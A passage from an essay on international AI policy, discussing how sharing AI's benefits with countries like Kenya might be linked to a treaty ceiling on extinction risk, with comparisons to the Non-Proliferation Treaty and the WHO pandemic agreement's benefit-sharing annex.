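A poor American who owns no shares in an AI company faces the same risk as a nurse in Kenya and has as good a claim on the company. A transfer from the American treasury to Kenya's would tax the American and give her nothing. A levy on developers' revenue, shared equally among everyone alive, would avoid this. But a 5% levy on $200 billion would come to only $1.25 each, and a banker in Zurich would get as much as the nurse. The argument for giving Kenya more has to rest on poverty, because exposure to the risk is the same everywhere.

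### What other governments could withhold

Kenya would be safer if host states accepted a ceiling, so it has a reason to support one without any further incentive. Governments that are tempted to refuse a ceiling might need one. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states, but noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities. Common standards may help all states, but each can gain by ignoring them, especially if it fears that they will hold back its own industry. Making access to AI's benefits conditional on joining would give each state a stronger reason to join.

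Sharing might also slow a race. A government that expects a guaranteed share of the gains has less to lose by coming second, so it may prefer the share to a risky project of its own. But Dennis and colleagues warn that in some models of competition, a leader that shares its technology brings the laggard closer to winning, so the laggard may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

The strategic argument implies that the host states should get the largest payments, because they would lose the most from a ceiling. Other countries could offer the United States money to hold its companies back. This might work, but it would reward a government for ending a danger it had allowed, and other governments might create dangers of their own in order to be paid to end them.

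### When joining two issues helps

Issue linkage means making agreement on one question conditional on agreement on another. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the economic case for it in 1979. When one side would gain more from a deal than the other would lose, the winner could in principle pay the loser in cash. Governments find such payments hard to defend at home, but they can offer a concession on another issue instead.

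In this illustrative example, the Gulf state would lose more in business by enforcing the ceiling than it would gain in safety, and the host states would compensate it with access to medical AI.

| | Gulf state | Host states |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf state enforces the ceiling | −3 | +10 |
| Host states share medical AI | +4 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +9 |

As with vote trading, neither measure would pass alone, but together they leave both sides better off because each side gives up something worth more to the other. If the host states lost 12 from sharing instead of 1, no package of these two measures would suit both sides.

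Adding an issue can also ruin an agreement, as the negotiation scholar James Sebenius showed in 1983. Suppose a ceiling needs the approval of ten governments, each 95% likely to give it. If they decide independently, the ceiling has about a 60% chance of passing. If a sharing scheme has to pass too, and each government is only 80% likely to approve it, the chance that all ten approve both falls to about 6%. But if even one of the ten would never accept a ceiling without the sharing scheme, the ceiling alone has no chance, compared with about 6% for the two together.

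Linkage also makes a dispute over one issue spread to the other. If the host states stop sharing medical AI, the Gulf state may feel free to welcome the runaway developer. Such retaliation is acceptable in a trade agreement, where both sides lose some money, but under a ceiling on extinction risk it would endanger people who had no part in the dispute.

### The nuclear exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the usual model for a bargain of this kind. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Unlike the 1946 plan, the treaty left dangerous plants under national control.

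Countries have long disputed whether Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Power reactors usually need 3% to 5%, and bombs about 90%. The same machines can produce both, and enriching uranium to 4% takes well over half of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Iran argues that Article IV covers enrichment. The United States disagrees, because the treaty doesn't mention enrichment and allows only peaceful uses. A 2015 agreement left the legal question open and let Iran enrich to 3.67%, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later enriched to 60%, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

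The dispute arose because the benefit on offer included much of what the treaty was meant to prevent. The United Arab Emirates accepted a safer exchange in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation. It can buy reactor fuel without owning the machines that make it. The equivalent for AI would be selling a country access to a system without giving it the chips to train one.

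Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but largely through deals between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. States without the weapons have therefore kept their side of the exchange for more than fifty years while waiting for the nuclear states to disarm. A member can also take the benefits and then leave. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

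Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The exchange is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees also persuaded allies to go without. About 190 states belong to the treaty and only about 30 run power reactors, so most members got little electricity out of Article IV. They probably joined mainly because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb. A ceiling on extinction risk would similarly be worth having for a country like Kenya, even without a share of the benefits.

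### The pandemic annex

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries shared virus samples quickly but got vaccines later than richer countries. The Pandemic Agreement, adopted by the World Health Organization's member states in May 2025, was meant to prevent a repeat. In a pandemic, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments to the WHO and reserve another 10% for it at cost. But governments could not agree on the terms for sharing pathogens and the products made from them, so they left those terms to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

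Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. They then planned to ask for another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

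African countries and a wider alliance of developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before they get any pathogen data. The European Union prefers open databases with several ways to get access. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries also want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously, in which case nobody could tell which company owed a share of its vaccines. Sharing the proceeds of a published AI model would be hard for the same reason, because its developer may not know who is using it.

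The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told a European Parliament subcommittee that the whole pandemic agreement was "kept hostage by this annex" (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). He called developing countries' demand for contracts with drug companies a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for the developing countries' alliance, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". In September, one bloc after another made the same demand (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

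Linking sample sharing to benefit sharing has delayed terms that could already be helping people, and an Ebola outbreak was spreading fast in the Democratic Republic of Congo while the negotiators met. But a country that hands over its samples first has nothing left to bargain with, so its government would be unwise to settle for a promise of benefits. The rest of the agreement offers little reassurance, because governments promise to spread vaccine production more evenly through measures taken "as appropriate" (WHO, 2025).

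The September round ended without consensus, though Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found positions moving closer. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" on both access and benefits but no finished text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), which reports that three more rounds are planned for January, February and March. Member states now aim to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

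A narrower bargain, over flu samples, has worked. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza. Manufacturers that receive samples under it sign contracts and choose from a list of contributions, such as donating a tenth of their pandemic vaccine. The framework covers only one kind of virus, and Indonesia had samples that the companies needed.

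### Proposals that tie benefits to AI safety

Kenya has nothing like virus samples to withhold from AI companies, so most proposals for AI start from what the states hosting those companies, and their allies, control. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation to certify countries whose regulation meets minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them chips. To stay certified, members would have to write these rules into their own laws. Each government would then enforce the system by default, and several would have to act together to avoid doing so.

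Belfield relies on chips alone. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, and the same agency would promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. Exporters could probably enforce this, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good. Belfield models his plan on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it shares the treaty's weakness over enrichment, because the reward for compliance is the equipment needed to train a frontier model.

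*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a treaty of its own, also presents benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are behind the frontier. It adds that other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign if the United States and China both restricted trade with uncertified countries. That is true, but the pressure would fall mostly on those other countries, and a country that had to choose between keeping its own rules and keeping access to the American and Chinese markets would hardly be consenting freely.

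Dennis and colleagues sort what could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They worry that sharing the first two could help people to misuse AI, that a rich state could break its promise once others had come to rely on it, and that it could use the benefits to push weaker states around. Their categories can be split further to show which benefits would suit a bargain over extinction risk:

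| What the host state shares | Effect on extinction risk | How easily it can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training data | Could raise it, if the recipient trains its own frontier model | Hard after delivery |
| Access through the developer's computers | Adds little | Overnight, as in June 2026 |
| Published models | Could raise it, if the models are dangerous | Impossible |
| Yearly payments | None directly | At the next budget |
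| Company shares, handed over in advance | None directly | Only by seizing or diluting them |

Most of the benefits that a host state can't take back are dangerous, but shares are the exception. Dennis and colleagues describe an international fund that would buy stakes in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so that payments would grow as the technology displaced more workers. Shareholders also gain from a looser ceiling, so the fund might make voters more willing to take risks. That would be fair if everyone held an equal stake, but governments that kept the dividends would have a reason to vote for more risk.

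Voluntary promises have a poor record. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, would have companies pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI had a similar scheme that capped investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments have done little better. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations' foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

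The UN's own plan for AI would help developing countries without asking for restraint in return. Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in those countries, with a target of $3 billion from voluntary contributions, or less than 50 cents per person. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise includes both help for developing countries and monitoring of frontier models, but doesn't make one depend on the other. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, find that AI governance still lacks systematic ways to share benefits. The framework that Guterres requested at the Bridgetown summit concerns safety, so safety and benefit sharing remain largely separate in the UN's work.

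### Separate votes on one package

Supporters of the proposal can reply that linkage doesn't require a single electorate. The world's voters and the host state's voters could vote separately on one treaty that sets both a risk ceiling and a scale of benefits, and the treaty would take effect only if both groups approved it. Voting on a package in this way would give both sides the outcome they prefer in the payoff example.

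The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the package does more than give the host state a say in the risk. It also gives the world's voters a say over the host state's money, so states no longer decide alone how benefits are shared across borders. The negotiators also gain a good deal of power, because voters can only accept or reject the package as written.

A promise to share the benefits of AI is harder for some host states to keep than for others. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, Congress has to approve the spending, and a later Congress can pass a law that overrides the treaty in domestic law. Shares or a deposit transferred before training begins would protect the world's voters better than annual payments. A levy that companies paid as a condition of their licence would give less protection than the upfront transfer but more than the annual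 payments.

The treaty also has to treat the two kinds of breach differently. If the host state stopped sharing, it should lose its deposit and any chance of a higher ceiling, but the existing ceiling should still bind everyone. Otherwise the nurse would lose her medicines and also face a greater risk of death.

The pandemic talks suggest that a treaty should set the ceiling first. It could impose a low ceiling immediately and unconditionally, and require a benefit-sharing package only for raising it. A long argument about benefits would then delay the riskier projects but leave the protection in place, which gives the host state a reason to settle. In effect, the host state would share benefits in exchange for permission to take more risk. But its government would first have to accept the low ceiling, and today, when no limit exists, it gains by prolonging the talks.

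Most decisions about how to spend the benefits could stay national. Dennis and colleagues note that outsiders who choose how a country spends a large transfer invite resentment, while payments through its government may never reach the people they were meant for. A treaty could settle how much Kenya receives and let its parliament choose between hospitals and schools. But if the claim belongs to the people at risk, the nurse could fairly ask to receive her share directly.
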